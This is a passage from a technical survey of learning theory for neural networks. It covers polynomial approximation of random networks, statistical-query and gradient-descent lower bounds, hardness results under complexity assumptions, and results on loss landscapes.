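When an input $x$ is fixed before the weights are drawn, every sum $\langle w_j,x\rangle$ is exactly a standard Gaussian, whatever $x$ is, because $x$ has norm $\sqrt d$ and each weight has variance $1/d$. So it is enough to approximate $\sigma$ well on the values a standard Gaussian usually takes.

Hermite polynomials are suited to this. Write $\sigma=\sum_k a_kh_k$, where $h_k$ is the Hermite polynomial of degree $k$, scaled so that $h_k(Z)^2$ has mean 1. Cutting the sum off after degree $q$ gives a polynomial $p$ with

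$$\mathbb E\big[(\sigma(Z)-p(Z))^2\big]=\sum_{k>q}a_k^2 .$$

Replacing $\sigma$ by $p$ in every hidden neuron turns the network into a polynomial $g$ of degree $q$ in the inputs. The output weights $v_j$ are independent with mean 0 and variance $1/m$, so the weighted errors of different neurons are uncorrelated. The mean squared difference between $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ over the random weights is therefore again $\sum_{k>q}a_k^2$, for any number of hidden neurons.

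For the normalised ReLU, the squares $a_k^2$ add up to 1. The constant term accounts for 31.8% of this total, the linear term for 50%, the quadratic term for 15.9% and the term of degree 4 for 1.3%. The term of degree 3 is zero, and everything above degree 4 adds up to 0.93%. A polynomial of degree 4 thus has a root-mean-square error of $\sqrt{0.0093}\approx0.096$, while always predicting 0 has an error of 1. Without the factor $\sqrt2$, the approximation is

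$$\max\{0,z\}\approx0.150+0.5z+0.299z^2-0.0166z^4 .$$

The right-hand side is 2.08 at $z=2$ and −0.07 at $z=-1$, but −131 at $z=10$. The polynomial is accurate only in the range where a Gaussian is likely to fall.

So far $x$ was a single fixed input. Now let $x$ come from a distribution $\mathcal D$ that does not depend on the weights $W$. Then we can average over the weights first:

$$\mathbb E_W\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\,\mathbb E_W\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]=\sum_{k>q}a_k^2 .$$

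This exchange is the step that requires the inputs to be fixed before the weights are drawn. If $\mathcal D$ could depend on $W$, the sums $\langle w_j,x\rangle$ might not be Gaussian.

### Passing the error through more layers

For deeper networks, Daniely and colleagues replace the activation in every layer with its truncated Hermite expansion. The result, which they call a shadow network, has the same random weights as the original but computes a polynomial.

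Let $y$ be the outputs of a hidden layer with $m$ neurons, and $\tilde y$ the outputs of the same layer in the shadow network. A neuron in the next layer has random weights $w$ that are independent of both. Given $\tilde y$, the sum $\langle w,\tilde y\rangle$ is Gaussian with variance $\|\tilde y\|^2/m$. This variance is an average over many independent neurons, so it is close to 1 when the layer is wide. With 10,000 ReLU neurons, the corresponding average for $y$ typically deviates from 1 by about 2%. The next layer's sums are therefore nearly standard Gaussians too, and the same polynomial $p$ works there.

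The error of the new neuron has two parts:

$$\sigma(\langle w,y\rangle)-p(\langle w,\tilde y\rangle)=\big[\sigma(\langle w,y\rangle)-\sigma(\langle w,\tilde y\rangle)\big]+\big[\sigma(\langle w,\tilde y\rangle)-p(\langle w,\tilde y\rangle)\big].$$

The first bracket is the error from the layer below, which the activation can enlarge by a factor of at most its Lipschitz constant $L$. The second bracket is a new truncation error, about the same size $t$ as in the first layer. If the root-mean-square error in the layer below is $e$, the error in the current layer is at most about $Le+t$. For ReLU networks with three hidden layers, the errors after each layer are at most about $t$, $2.41t$ and $4.41t$, and these are harmless if $t$ is small enough.

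The degree grows much faster than the error. To bring $4.41t$ below 0.1, the expansion in each layer needs a degree of about 30. Composing three such polynomials gives a total degree of $30^3=27{,}000$. That degree is still a constant, so the running time remains polynomial in the size of the network, but it is too long for anyone to run the algorithm.

### Learning the polynomial

The learner has no access to the weights and never constructs the shadow network. Some polynomial of the right degree fits the labels well, so polynomial regression with the square loss is enough to find a good predictor. With 100 input variables and degree 4, the regression has to fit about 4.6 million coefficients.

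Stochastic gradient descent on a ReLU network can also be the learning algorithm. Earlier work showed that it learns low-degree polynomials if the trained network is large enough, and most random networks are close to such a polynomial. The trained network can be much larger than the target, and its weights need not resemble the target's.

### How large the exponent is

For a normalised ReLU at depth 2 and an error of 0.1, the theorem's general bound has an exponent of about 3.9 million, ignoring the constants hidden in the $O$-notation. The network's size raised to that power is polynomial, but the bound is too large to be useful in practice.

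Most of this comes from the generality of the bound. At depth 2, a simpler argument gives a much lower degree. The sum $\sum_k k\,a_k^2$ equals the mean of $\sigma'(Z)^2$, which is at most $L^2$, so the terms above degree $q$ contribute at most $L^2/(q+1)$ to the squared error. With $L=\sqrt2$ and a target of $0.1^2$, a degree of about 200 is enough. The same degree works for every activation with that Lipschitz constant. For the ReLU, the exact coefficients calculated above reduce the degree to 4 when the output has no activation.

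The dependence on $\varepsilon$ is a more serious limit. The ReLU has a kink at 0, which makes its Hermite coefficients shrink slowly. At depth 2, a root-mean-square error of 0.001 takes a degree of about 1,900. For some sigmoid and ReLU-like activations, Daniely and colleagues improve the running time to

$$\bar d^{\,\mathrm{polylog}(1/\varepsilon)} .$$

This is quasi-polynomial even if $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/\bar d$. Smoothness helps, as the error function $\mathrm{erf}(z)$, a smooth S-shaped curve, illustrates. Its squared coefficients shrink exponentially, so after normalisation an error of 0.001 requires only degree 23 at depth 2.

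It seems to be open whether some algorithm can learn random networks on every fixed input distribution in time that is also polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. The algorithms with that running time in the previous section are for Gaussian inputs.

### Why this does not contradict the 2020 theorem

In the 2020 theorem of Daniely and Vardi, the weights are also random, and yet learning is hard. The two results measure different quantities. If $\ell(W,\mathcal D)$ is the learner's loss on the network with weights $W$ and the input distribution $\mathcal D$, they concern

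$$\max_{\mathcal D}\,\mathbb E_W\big[\ell(W,\mathcal D)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb E_W\big[\max_{\mathcal D}\,\ell(W,\mathcal D)\big].$$

On the left, the adversary chooses $\mathcal D$ before $W$ is drawn, as in the 2023 theorem. On the right, the adversary chooses the worst $\mathcal D$ for each $W$, as in the 2020 theorem. The right-hand side is never smaller, and it can be much larger when each distribution is bad for only a few networks but every network has some distribution that is bad for it.

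The polynomial approximation shows how an adversary can use this freedom. Take a neuron with 10,000 inputs and Xavier weights $w$. For an input fixed in advance, $\langle w,x\rangle$ lies outside the range from −5 to 5 less than once in a million draws. An adversary who has seen $w$ can choose an input of the same norm in the direction of $w$, which makes $\langle w,x\rangle$ about 100. There the polynomial of degree 4 gives about −1.7 million instead of 100. A learner might use a different approximation, but the 2020 proof constructs inputs on which no efficient learner succeeds.

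About half of the labels in that proof's hard samples are 0, which requires every hidden neuron to be off. When the input has a million coordinates, the network has about 190 hidden neurons. For an input fixed before the weights are drawn, each neuron is off with probability 1/2, so all are off with probability $2^{-190}$. An adversary who knows the weights can easily produce such inputs, because 190 equations in a million unknowns almost always have a solution.

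An adversary who chooses the input distribution after seeing the weights gains little if there are only a few options. If the choice is among ten distributions listed before the weights are drawn, the expected loss is at most ten times the bound for a single fixed distribution, because the largest of ten losses is at most their sum. The hardness proof uses a much larger set of input distributions, which contains a suitable one for almost every weight matrix.

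### Which of the other differences matter

The two theorems also differ in the length of the inputs, the number of hidden neurons, the second layer and the clipping. To see whether any of these explains their different results, we can keep the 2020 network and change only the order in which the inputs and weights are chosen.

Suppose that the $m$ neurons have independent Gaussian weights with variance $\tau^2$, and fix an input $x$ of any length. Each neuron's output then has mean $\tau\|x\|/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Their sum has mean

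$$\mu=\frac{m\,\tau\|x\|}{\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

and its variance is $\frac{\pi-1}{m}\mu^2$. For $m=190$, the sum typically deviates from $\mu$ by about 11%. A predictor that simply returns $\mu$, clipped to $[0,1]$, therefore has an expected square loss of at most $(\pi-1)/190\approx0.011$.

This predictor uses only the length of the input and needs no examples. By Markov's inequality, its loss exceeds 1/10 for at most about 11% of weight matrices, so it meets the standard that the 2020 theorem proves impossible when the inputs are chosen after the weights. The architecture, the distribution of the weights and the permitted input lengths are the same in both cases, so the difference in hardness comes only from the order in which the inputs and weights are chosen.

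The calculation also shows how little the other differences contribute:

- **Input length.** The bound of 0.011 holds for inputs of every length, so longer inputs don't make these networks hard when the inputs come first.
- **Width.** More neurons make the sum more predictable, so a wider layer makes the task easier in this order.
- **Second layer.** If all output weights are 1, the network is almost a function of the input's length. Xavier networks have output weights of both signs, which largely cancel this common part, so the learner has to find a polynomial.
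- **Clipping.** Clipping the target does not hurt the polynomial method. The learner can clip its own predictions too, which never moves them further from the labels.

The last two differences matter for the hardness proof, so the 2020 theorem doesn't show that ordinary Xavier networks, with random output signs and no clipping, are hard when the inputs are chosen after the weights. The calculation also relies on independent neurons. In a convolutional layer all neurons share one filter, so their sum need not concentrate in this way.

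### Later work on polynomial approximations

The degree that a random network needs depends strongly on its activation. Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, studied random networks in the limit of infinite width, with inputs on a sphere. They measured how much of a network's variance lies in components of each degree. In simulations on the ordinary sphere in three-dimensional space, with layers of 500 neurons, the following degrees captured 99% of the variance:

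| Hidden layers | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 4 | 15 |
| 40 | 3 | 135 |
| 60 | 2 | 547 |
| 80 | 1 | more than 1,537 |

The reason is how each layer changes the correlation between two nearby inputs. If their outputs from one layer have correlation $1-\delta$ for a small $\delta$, their outputs from the next have correlation about $1-c\,\delta$, where $c$ is the mean of $\sigma'(Z)^2$ for a network without biases. For the ReLU, $c$ is exactly 1. For the normalised tanh it is larger than 1, so each layer enlarges small differences and makes the function more jagged. The simulations use inputs with only three coordinates, but they suggest that ReLU networks need a degree far below the 27,000 given by the layer-by-layer bound.

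When the inputs are uniformly random bits, learning doesn't require random weights. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, consider constant-depth networks whose weight matrices have bounded spectral norm, so they stretch any vector by at most a constant factor. If the activations are smooth, like tanh or the sigmoid, every such network can be approximated by a polynomial of degree at most a power of $\log d$, with error as small as any fixed power of $1/d$. Regression then learns all these networks in quasi-polynomial time, even if an adversary chose the weights.

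Ren and colleagues face the same problem that an adversary can exploit, which is that the polynomial approximation grows very large outside its interval. They look at the first layer in which some neuron's sum leaves the interval. In earlier layers every sum is still inside it, so the values stay bounded. They choose the interval wide enough that the very large values produced afterwards contribute almost nothing on average. A wider interval requires a higher degree, but with a constant number of layers the total degree stays small.

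This is compatible with the hardness of learning depth-3 ReLU networks on uniform bits, which Daniely and Vardi proved in 2021. Their result rules out polynomial-time algorithms but not quasi-polynomial-time ones, and the ReLU is not smooth enough for the new theorem to apply. The networks in the 2021 result may also have weights that grow with the dimension.

Random networks are learnable because they are close to low-degree polynomials, but this also makes them a limited model of what deep networks do. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) instead considers a large set of labels arranged in an unknown hierarchy. The simplest labels are thresholds of low-degree polynomials of the input, and every other label is a threshold of a low-degree polynomial of simpler labels. In an image, for example, the simplest labels might mark dark regions, the next wheels, and the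 next cars. Stochastic gradient descent, applied layer by layer to a residual network, learns all the labels in polynomial time. The hierarchy can be deep enough to contain any circuit of polynomial size.

The learner gets more help here than in the other settings, because every training example comes with all its labels, including the intermediate ones. Without the intermediate labels, a circuit that computes a cryptographic function would probably be impossible to learn. Daniely also shows that a suitable hierarchy can arise by chance in a circuit where each gate depends on a constant number of bits from the previous layer. Each extra label is a majority vote over a few randomly chosen gates, some of them negated. With enough of these labels, a simple hierarchy exists with high probability for all possible inputs at once, so learning is efficient even if an adversary picks the input distribution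 after the random draw.

### Who chooses what, and when

The table lists the main results for target networks by the order in which the inputs and weights are chosen. "Hard" means no polynomial-time learner exists under the assumption in question, and "learnable" means a polynomial-time learner exists. "Hard to learn accurately" marks theorems that rule out polynomial-time learners only when the required error is very small.

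| First choice | Second choice | Network | Verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary picks weights and inputs | None | Depth 2, no output activation | Hard | Daniely and Vardi, 2021 |
| Random weights | Adversary picks inputs | Depth 2, clipped output | Hard | Daniely and Vardi, 2020 |
| Adversary picks inputs | Random weights | Any constant depth | Learnable to any constant error, for most weights | Daniely and colleagues, 2023 |
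| Gaussian inputs | Adversary picks weights | Depth 2, positive output weights, no biases | Learnable | *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* |
| Gaussian inputs | Adversary picks weights | Depth 2, output weights of both signs, no biases | Open | *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* |
| Gaussian inputs | Adversary picks weights | Depth 2, both signs, biases, slightly noisy labels | Hard | *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* |
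| Gaussian inputs | Adversary picks weights | Depth 3, ReLU at the output | Hard to learn accurately | Daniely and Vardi, 2021 |
| Gaussian inputs | Adversary picks weights, then noise changes them | Depth 2, no output activation | Learnable | Awasthi and colleagues |
| Gaussian inputs | Adversary picks weights, then noise changes them | Depth 3, ReLU at the output | Hard to learn accurately | Daniely and colleagues, 2023 |
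| Uniform bits | Adversary picks weights | Depth 3, ReLU at the output | Hard | Daniely and Vardi, 2021 |
| Uniform bits | Adversary picks weights with bounded spectral norm | Constant depth, smooth activations | Learnable in quasi-polynomial time | Ren and colleagues |

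## Deep random networks and the limits of gradient-like algorithms

The polynomial-time algorithm for random networks in the previous section works at any constant depth, though the exponent in its running time grows quickly with the depth. Statistical-query (SQ) algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data, cannot learn random networks once the depth grows faster than $\log n$, at least with activations such as the sign function. Unlike the hardness theorems of the earlier sections, these lower bounds need no unproved assumption, but they apply only to SQ algorithms.

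### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model in the 1990s. The learner submits a function $\varphi(x,y)$ of an input and its label, together with a tolerance $\tau$, and receives some number within $\tau$ of the average $\mathbb E[\varphi(x,y)]$. Estimating such an average from real data takes about $1/\tau^2$ examples, so a tolerance of 0.001 takes about a million. An efficient SQ algorithm makes polynomially many queries, with tolerances no smaller than one over a polynomial.

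Correlational queries are those of the form $\varphi(x,y)=g(x)\,y$, and gradient descent on the square loss needs no others. If the model computes $h_\theta(x)$ with weights $\theta$, the gradient of its loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E\big[(h_\theta(x)-y)^2\big]=2\,\mathbb E\big[h_\theta(x)\nabla_\theta h_\theta(x)\big]-2\,\mathbb E\big[y\,\nabla_\theta h_\theta(x)\big].$$

The first term doesn't involve the labels, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute it. The second term is a list of correlational queries, one for each weight.

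When the labels are 1 or −1, general queries are no more powerful, since

$$\varphi(x,y)=\frac{\varphi(x,1)+\varphi(x,-1)}2+y\cdot\frac{\varphi(x,1)-\varphi(x,-1)}2 ,$$

and again only the second part depends on the labels. With real-valued labels, a general query can use $y^2$ or any other function of $y$, and this sometimes helps a great deal.

Parity functions show how little can be learned from an average. Let the inputs be uniformly random strings of $n$ signs, and let the label be the product of the signs in a hidden subset. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is 0, and the $2^n$ parities are orthogonal unit vectors. If a function $g$ has length at most 1, its squared correlations with the parities sum to at most 1, so at most $1/\tau^2$ parities have a correlation with $g$ above $\tau$.

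For $n=100$ and $\tau=0.001$, that is at most a million out of about $1.3\times10^{30}$ parities. Since 0 is a valid answer for all the others, each answer of 0 rules out at most a million candidates, and the learner needs about $10^{24}$ queries to rule them all out. Yet Gaussian elimination finds the subset from slightly more than 100 examples.

### How correlations fade with depth

*On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019) proved a similar result for random networks. The inputs are uniformly random strings of $n$ signs, and each hidden layer has $n$ neurons with random Gaussian weights, so no adversary chooses the input distribution or the weights. Every neuron outputs the sign of its weighted sum.

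The proof follows two inputs through the network. A neuron with random weights cuts space in half along a random plane, and this plane separates two vectors at an angle $\theta$ with probability $\theta/\pi$. On average, then, a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of the next layer's outputs differ. If the two vectors have correlation $c=\cos\theta$, the expected correlation after the layer is

$$1-\frac{2\theta}\pi=\frac2\pi\arcsin c .$$

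The table shows the results of applying this formula repeatedly to two pairs of inputs, where each input has 1,000 signs. The inputs in one pair differ in 50 signs, and those in the other differ in one.

| Layers passed | Correlation, first pair | Places that differ | Correlation, second pair | Places that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 50 | 0.998 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.713 | 144 | 0.960 | 20 |
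| 2 | 0.505 | 247 | 0.819 | 91 |
| 3 | 0.337 | 331 | 0.611 | 195 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 391 | 0.418 | 291 |
| 5 | 0.141 | 430 | 0.275 | 363 |
| 6 | 0.090 | 455 | 0.177 | 411 |

Even inputs that are almost identical move apart within a few layers. Once the correlation is small, $\arcsin c$ is close to $c$, so each further layer multiplies the correlation by about $2/\pi\approx0.64$. After 16 layers, the first pair's expected correlation is about 0.001.

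In any single network, the correlation fluctuates around these values by about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.03 in this example, so it doesn't keep shrinking. But a positive fluctuation becomes almost exactly as likely as a negative one, and the average over all networks continues to fall. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that the imbalance between positive and negative correlations shrinks by a constant factor in every layer.

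What matters for an SQ learner is how strongly a query $g$ correlates with the network's output $f_W$. The square of this correlation, averaged over the random weights $W$, is

$$\mathbb E_W\Big[\big(\mathbb E_x[g(x)f_W(x)]\big)^2\Big]=\mathbb E_{x,x'}\Big[g(x)\,g(x')\;\mathbb E_W\big[f_W(x)f_W(x')\big]\Big].$$

The inner average on the right is the expected correlation between the outputs on two inputs, which is exponentially small in the depth unless the inputs are equal or opposite. For any given query, the answer is therefore close to 0 for almost every network. This calculation fixes the inputs and averages over the weights, as does the proof that constant-depth random networks are learnable, so the two results differ only because of the depth.

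For a network of depth $h$, an SQ learner therefore needs a number of queries, or a precision, that grows exponentially with $h$. This is more than polynomial in $n$ if $h$ grows faster than $\log n$. The bound is of the right order, because the linear function that multiplies the input by all the weight matrices and leaves out the activations has a correlation of roughly $0.8^h$ with the network. This is about 0.1 for 10 layers and 0.01 for 20.

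Das and colleagues also looked for signs that very deep random networks are hard for every algorithm, as a cryptographic function would be. When the depth is of order $\log n$ or more and $k$ is well below $n^{1/4}$, the outputs on any $k$ inputs, no two of them equal or opposite, are nearly independent coin flips. This suggests such hardness but doesn't prove it, because a learner may use far more than $n^{1/4}$ examples.

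### Training networks to imitate random ones

Das and colleagues also tested whether standard training methods can learn random networks in practice. They built random "teacher" networks with 512 inputs, 50 neurons per layer and between 2 and 20 layers, using sign, ReLU or sigmoid activations. Each teacher labelled 10 million random inputs yes or no. They then trained a "student" network on these labels.

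The students had several advantages. They had the same width as the teacher and were either equally deep or two layers deeper. They also used the same activation, except that ReLU replaced the sign function, which has no useful gradient. The experimenters used dropout, batch normalisation and skip connections, and tuned all the training settings. A teacher with 11 layers has only about 50,000 weights, so there were about 200 examples for each weight, and a lack of data is unlikely to explain failure.

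Das and colleagues measured success by the AUC, the probability that the student gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. The AUC was close to 1 for shallow teachers and fell to 0.5, the value for guessing, as depth increased. For sign and ReLU teachers the decline was fairly steady. For sigmoid teachers the AUC was still 0.95 at depth 11 and then dropped sharply to 0.5, which they could not explain. Students up to twice as wide did no better.

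The experiments show that random networks become hard to learn at moderate depths, even for training methods that the SQ theorem doesn't strictly cover. They use only one width and one input size, so they can't confirm an exponential rate.

### From the sign function to ReLU

For ReLU teachers, Das and colleagues had simulations and a conjecture but no proof. Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale (2020), in *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to ReLU, tanh and most other activations. They first shift and rescale the activation so that its output on a standard Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1. For the ReLU, the correlation $c$ between two inputs then becomes

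$$\frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}+c\,(\pi-\arccos c)-1}{\pi-1}$$

after one layer. Starting from 0.9, this gives 0.867, 0.827 and 0.778, so correlations fade more slowly than with the sign function. Small correlations shrink by a factor of about 0.73 per layer. In general this factor is the square of $\mathbb E[Z\sigma(Z)]$ for a standard Gaussian $Z$, which measures how close the activation $\sigma$ is to a linear function. It is below 1 for every nonlinear activation.

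The shift to mean 0 is essential. If we only rescale the ReLU to $\sqrt2\max\{0,z\}$, as in the theorem about constant depth, the outputs for different inputs become more alike with depth. For two uncorrelated inputs, the correlation rises to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 after one, two and three layers, and eventually approaches 1. A very deep network is then nearly constant on typical inputs, and therefore easy to predict. This fits the simulations by Di Lillo and colleagues, in which ReLU networks needed polynomials of lower degree as they became very deep. Das and colleagues normalised the outputs of every layer in their experiments because the labels otherwise became trivial to learn.

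Agarwal and colleagues also showed that an efficient SQ learner fails with at least constant probability over the weights, whereas Das and colleagues had shown only that this probability is positive. The new theorem applies to networks with wide hidden layers, where each layer's output is rescaled to length 1. Daniely and Vardi's 2020 theorem covers all efficient algorithms and already applies at depth 2, but it requires the RSAT assumption and inputs chosen after the weights.

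The nearly perpendicular representations that make a deep random network a hard target to learn also make it easier to train. If the last hidden layer maps all the training inputs to nearly perpendicular vectors, gradient descent on the output weights can quickly fit any labels. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, in sufficiently wide and deep networks, the number of steps needed to reach a training error of $\varepsilon$ grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. A network that fits its training labels may still predict poorly on new inputs.

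### One hidden layer and Gaussian inputs

Correlations can also vanish in shallow networks if an adversary picks the weights. In June 2020, two groups independently proved lower bounds for networks with one hidden layer, no output activation, no biases and Gaussian inputs.

Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, constructed networks that behave like parities. Choose a set $S$ of $k$ input coordinates and create a hidden neuron for each of the $2^k$ patterns of signs, with that pattern as its weights. The output weight is the product of the signs in the pattern. For ReLU neurons and $S=\{1,2\}$, up to a constant factor, the network is

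$$|x_1+x_2|-|x_1-x_2|=\pm2\min\{|x_1|,|x_2|\},$$

with a plus if $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign and a minus otherwise. Changing the sign of one coordinate in $S$ changes the sign of the output. For larger even $k$, the same property holds.

If $S$ and $T$ are different sets, some coordinate belongs to only one of them. Flipping its sign reverses one network's output and leaves the other's unchanged. A Gaussian is symmetric under such flips, so the correlation between the two networks is exactly 0. With 1,000 inputs and $k=10$, each network has 1,024 hidden neurons, and there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ possible sets. In general, a learner that uses only correlational queries needs $n^{\Omega(\log m)}$ queries, or a correspondingly fine tolerance, to learn such networks with $m$ hidden neurons. This rules out polynomial-time gradient descent on the square loss, whatever model the learner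 trains, as long as the gradients are no more accurate than that tolerance.

The argument doesn't extend to all SQ algorithms, because the labels are real numbers. Goel and colleagues give the example of Hermite polynomials of degree $d$ in $n$ variables. There are about $n^d$ of them, all uncorrelated, but an SQ algorithm with more general queries learns them in time polynomial in $n$ and $\log d$. For classification, Goel and colleagues prove a lower bound that holds for every SQ algorithm. In this setting, the label is 1 or −1, and the network's output, passed through a function such as tanh, determines the probability of each.

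In their experiments, the target had 14 inputs and either 128 tanh neurons or 256 ReLU neurons. They used gradient descent to train networks with five times as many neurons on 6,000 examples. Training error fell almost to zero, but test error remained high. With 128 tanh neurons, the hidden set has seven coordinates. There are only 3,432 ways to choose seven coordinates out of 14, so a learner that knew the form of the target could try them all.

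The second group, Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), used a different construction to prove a stronger bound in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*. Correlational learners need either queries of accuracy $d^{-\Omega(k)}$ or exponentially many queries to learn networks with $k$ hidden neurons on $d$ inputs, even to a constant error. The exponent is proportional to the number of neurons rather than to its logarithm.

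Their hard networks depend only on a hidden plane, and within it they must be uncorrelated with all low-degree polynomials. One example has $2k$ ReLU neurons, for an even $k$, with directions spaced evenly around a circle and output weights that alternate between 1 and −1. The positive and negative parts cancel when the network is multiplied by any polynomial of degree below $k$ and averaged. Two randomly placed planes in 10,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with cosines of about 0.02. The correlation between the corresponding networks is roughly the $k$-th power of this number, or $10^{-17}$ for $k=10$.

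Such cancellation requires output weights of both signs. When all the output weights are positive, the main eigenvectors of the Hermite average of order 2 give the subspace that contains the important hidden directions. In the same paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues use this to reduce the problem to $k$ dimensions and then search for a network there. Their method was the first efficient one that needed no condition on the hidden weights, even for three neurons with positive output weights. The algorithm in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* also needs only correlational queries, so whether this kind of learner can succeed in polynomial time depends on the signs of the output weights.

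### Algorithms that ignore the choice of coordinates

Another restriction on the learner makes individual networks hard to learn, though the proof again needs an assumption. Shamir considers algorithms whose predictions do not change when the same invertible linear transformation is applied to all the inputs. Under the RSAT assumption, no such algorithm can efficiently learn even one fixed network $h_{W_\star}$ with linearly independent hidden weight vectors on all input distributions. Daniely and Vardi later used the same architecture, a clipped depth-2 network.

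This is because, for any other network $h_W$ of the same shape with linearly independent weights, some invertible matrix $M$ satisfies $W=M^\top W_\star$. So $h_W$ gives $x$ the same label that $h_{W_\star}$ gives $Mx$. A learner that succeeds on $h_{W_\star}$ for every input distribution succeeds on the inputs $Mx$. Since transforming the inputs doesn't affect its performance, it also succeeds on $h_W$ with the inputs $x$. It could therefore learn all these networks, including the hard ones.

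Stretching the data affects ordinary gradient descent, though rotating it doesn't, so the theorem doesn't apply to gradient descent directly. The theorem does apply if one first whitens the data, a common step that rescales the inputs so that all directions have equal variance. Daniely and Vardi later removed the restriction on the algorithm by drawing the transformation at random.

### Does SQ hardness mean that gradient descent fails?

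Researchers often read an SQ lower bound as a proof that gradient descent fails, which is largely right if every step averages the gradient over a very large number of examples and the gradients contain a little noise or rounding error. This reading does not hold in general for stochastic gradient descent, which bases each step on one example or a small batch.

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, measured how the batch size matters. Suppose the target is a random function from some class, with balanced labels of 1 and −1. Let $C$ be the average squared correlation between two random targets, which is $2^{-n}$ for parities. If gradient descent uses batches of $m$ examples and adds noise of size $\sigma$ to its gradients, the probability of a wrong prediction is at least

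$$\frac12-\frac J\sigma\Big(\frac1m+C\Big)^{1/4}.$$

Here $J$ is the total size of the gradients during training on random labels. For networks of polynomial size, $J/\sigma$ is at most polynomial. Suppose $J/\sigma=10$ and the targets are parities. With batches of a trillion examples, the error is at least 0.49 for any architecture and any starting weights, but with batches of 10,000 the bound is negative and so doesn't constrain the error.

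No such bound can hold for batches of one example. Abbe and Sandon prove that stochastic gradient descent on a suitable network of polynomial size can learn any class of targets that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The network and its starting weights depend only on the algorithm it imitates, not on the target. In effect, the network is a circuit that runs this algorithm, and the gradient steps store the examples and intermediate results in its weights. Stochastic gradient descent on such a network can learn parities, even with some noise in the gradients.

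Goel and colleagues conclude from this that an unconditional proof that stochastic gradient descent cannot learn small neural networks, whatever the architecture and starting weights, would also prove P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could find a small circuit that fits the data, and stochastic gradient descent could simulate that algorithm. The conditional theorems in the earlier sections still cover stochastic gradient descent from any starting weights, because it is an efficient algorithm.

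Nobody trains networks whose starting weights encode another learning algorithm, so we can infer little about ordinary training from universality. With random starting weights, all inputs play the same role at first. Abbe and Sandon use this symmetry to show that if noisy gradient descent fails on a random parity from every starting point, it also fails on a typical fixed parity from a random starting point. They conjecture that training from random weights, with full or stochastic gradients, fails whenever a random network has a negligible correlation with the target. There are also partial results for small batches. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 theorem by Abbe and co-authors that extends SQ lower bounds to stochastic gradient descent if the batches are large enough relative to the precision of the gradients.

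### Flat landscapes without bad local minima

One might expect gradient descent to fail because it gets stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the loss. Shamir gives a simple example in which this is not the problem. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is $\cos(2\pi\langle w_\star,x\rangle)$, and the learner adjusts $w$ in a function of the same form. The loss has a maximum at $w=0$ and minima at $w_\star$ and $-w_\star$, where it is 0, and there are no other points where the gradient vanishes. But unless $w$ or $w_\star$ is close to zero or $w$ is close to $-w_\star$, the loss is approximately

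$$1-e^{-2\pi^2\|w-w_\star\|^2}.$$

This value is about 3 billionths below 1 at a distance of 1 from $w_\star$, and about $5\times10^{-35}$ below 1 at a distance of 2. Rounding errors in the gradient would hide any trace of the target.

Changing the model doesn't help. Shamir proves that if $w_\star$ is long and the dimension is high, the gradient is almost independent of the direction of $w_\star$ for any periodic function of $\langle w_\star,x\rangle$ and any differentiable model. These periodic functions include piecewise linear ones that a network with one hidden layer can compute on a bounded range. The result also applies to many other smooth input distributions and needs no hardness assumption.

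Furman and colleagues found a similar combination of hardness and a well-behaved loss in tree tensor networks. In these models, each node of a tree combines the vectors from the nodes below it using a function that is linear in each vector separately. If we represent the bits 0 and 1 by the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, a node can compute "and", "or" or exclusive-or. A tree can therefore compute any logical formula in which every variable appears at most once, including a parity. Kearns's lower bound for parities then implies that full-batch gradient descent cannot learn tree tensor networks, or ReLU networks of width proportional to $n$, in polynomially many steps. Some targets in each class are therefore hard, but most could still be easy.

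Yet for every target the tree can represent, the loss has no bad local minima among minimum-norm weights, meaning the smallest weights that compute a given function. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps stays among these weights if it starts there. Furman and colleagues verified the theorem in the proof assistant Lean.

The difficulty may instead come from saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. For the parity of all $n$ bits, Furman and colleagues examine the saddle point at which every weight is 1/2. Within a small distance $r$ of this point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times $r^{n/2+1}$. For 64 bits and $r=0.1$, that is $10^{-33}$ times the constant. They present such saddles as a possible cause of slow learning, since they have not proved that gradient descent reaches this one or determined how long it would stay there.

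## How secure the underlying assumptions are

Apart from the lower bounds for SQ algorithms, the hardness results for improper learners all depend on unproved assumptions. Proving any of these assumptions would prove P ≠ NP. The evidence for them is that many people have failed to break them and that certain kinds of algorithm provably can't. Researchers can misjudge this sort of evidence. In the 2014 paper that introduced the method of scattered samples, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz relied on an assumption that turned out to be false.

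### A broad assumption that failed

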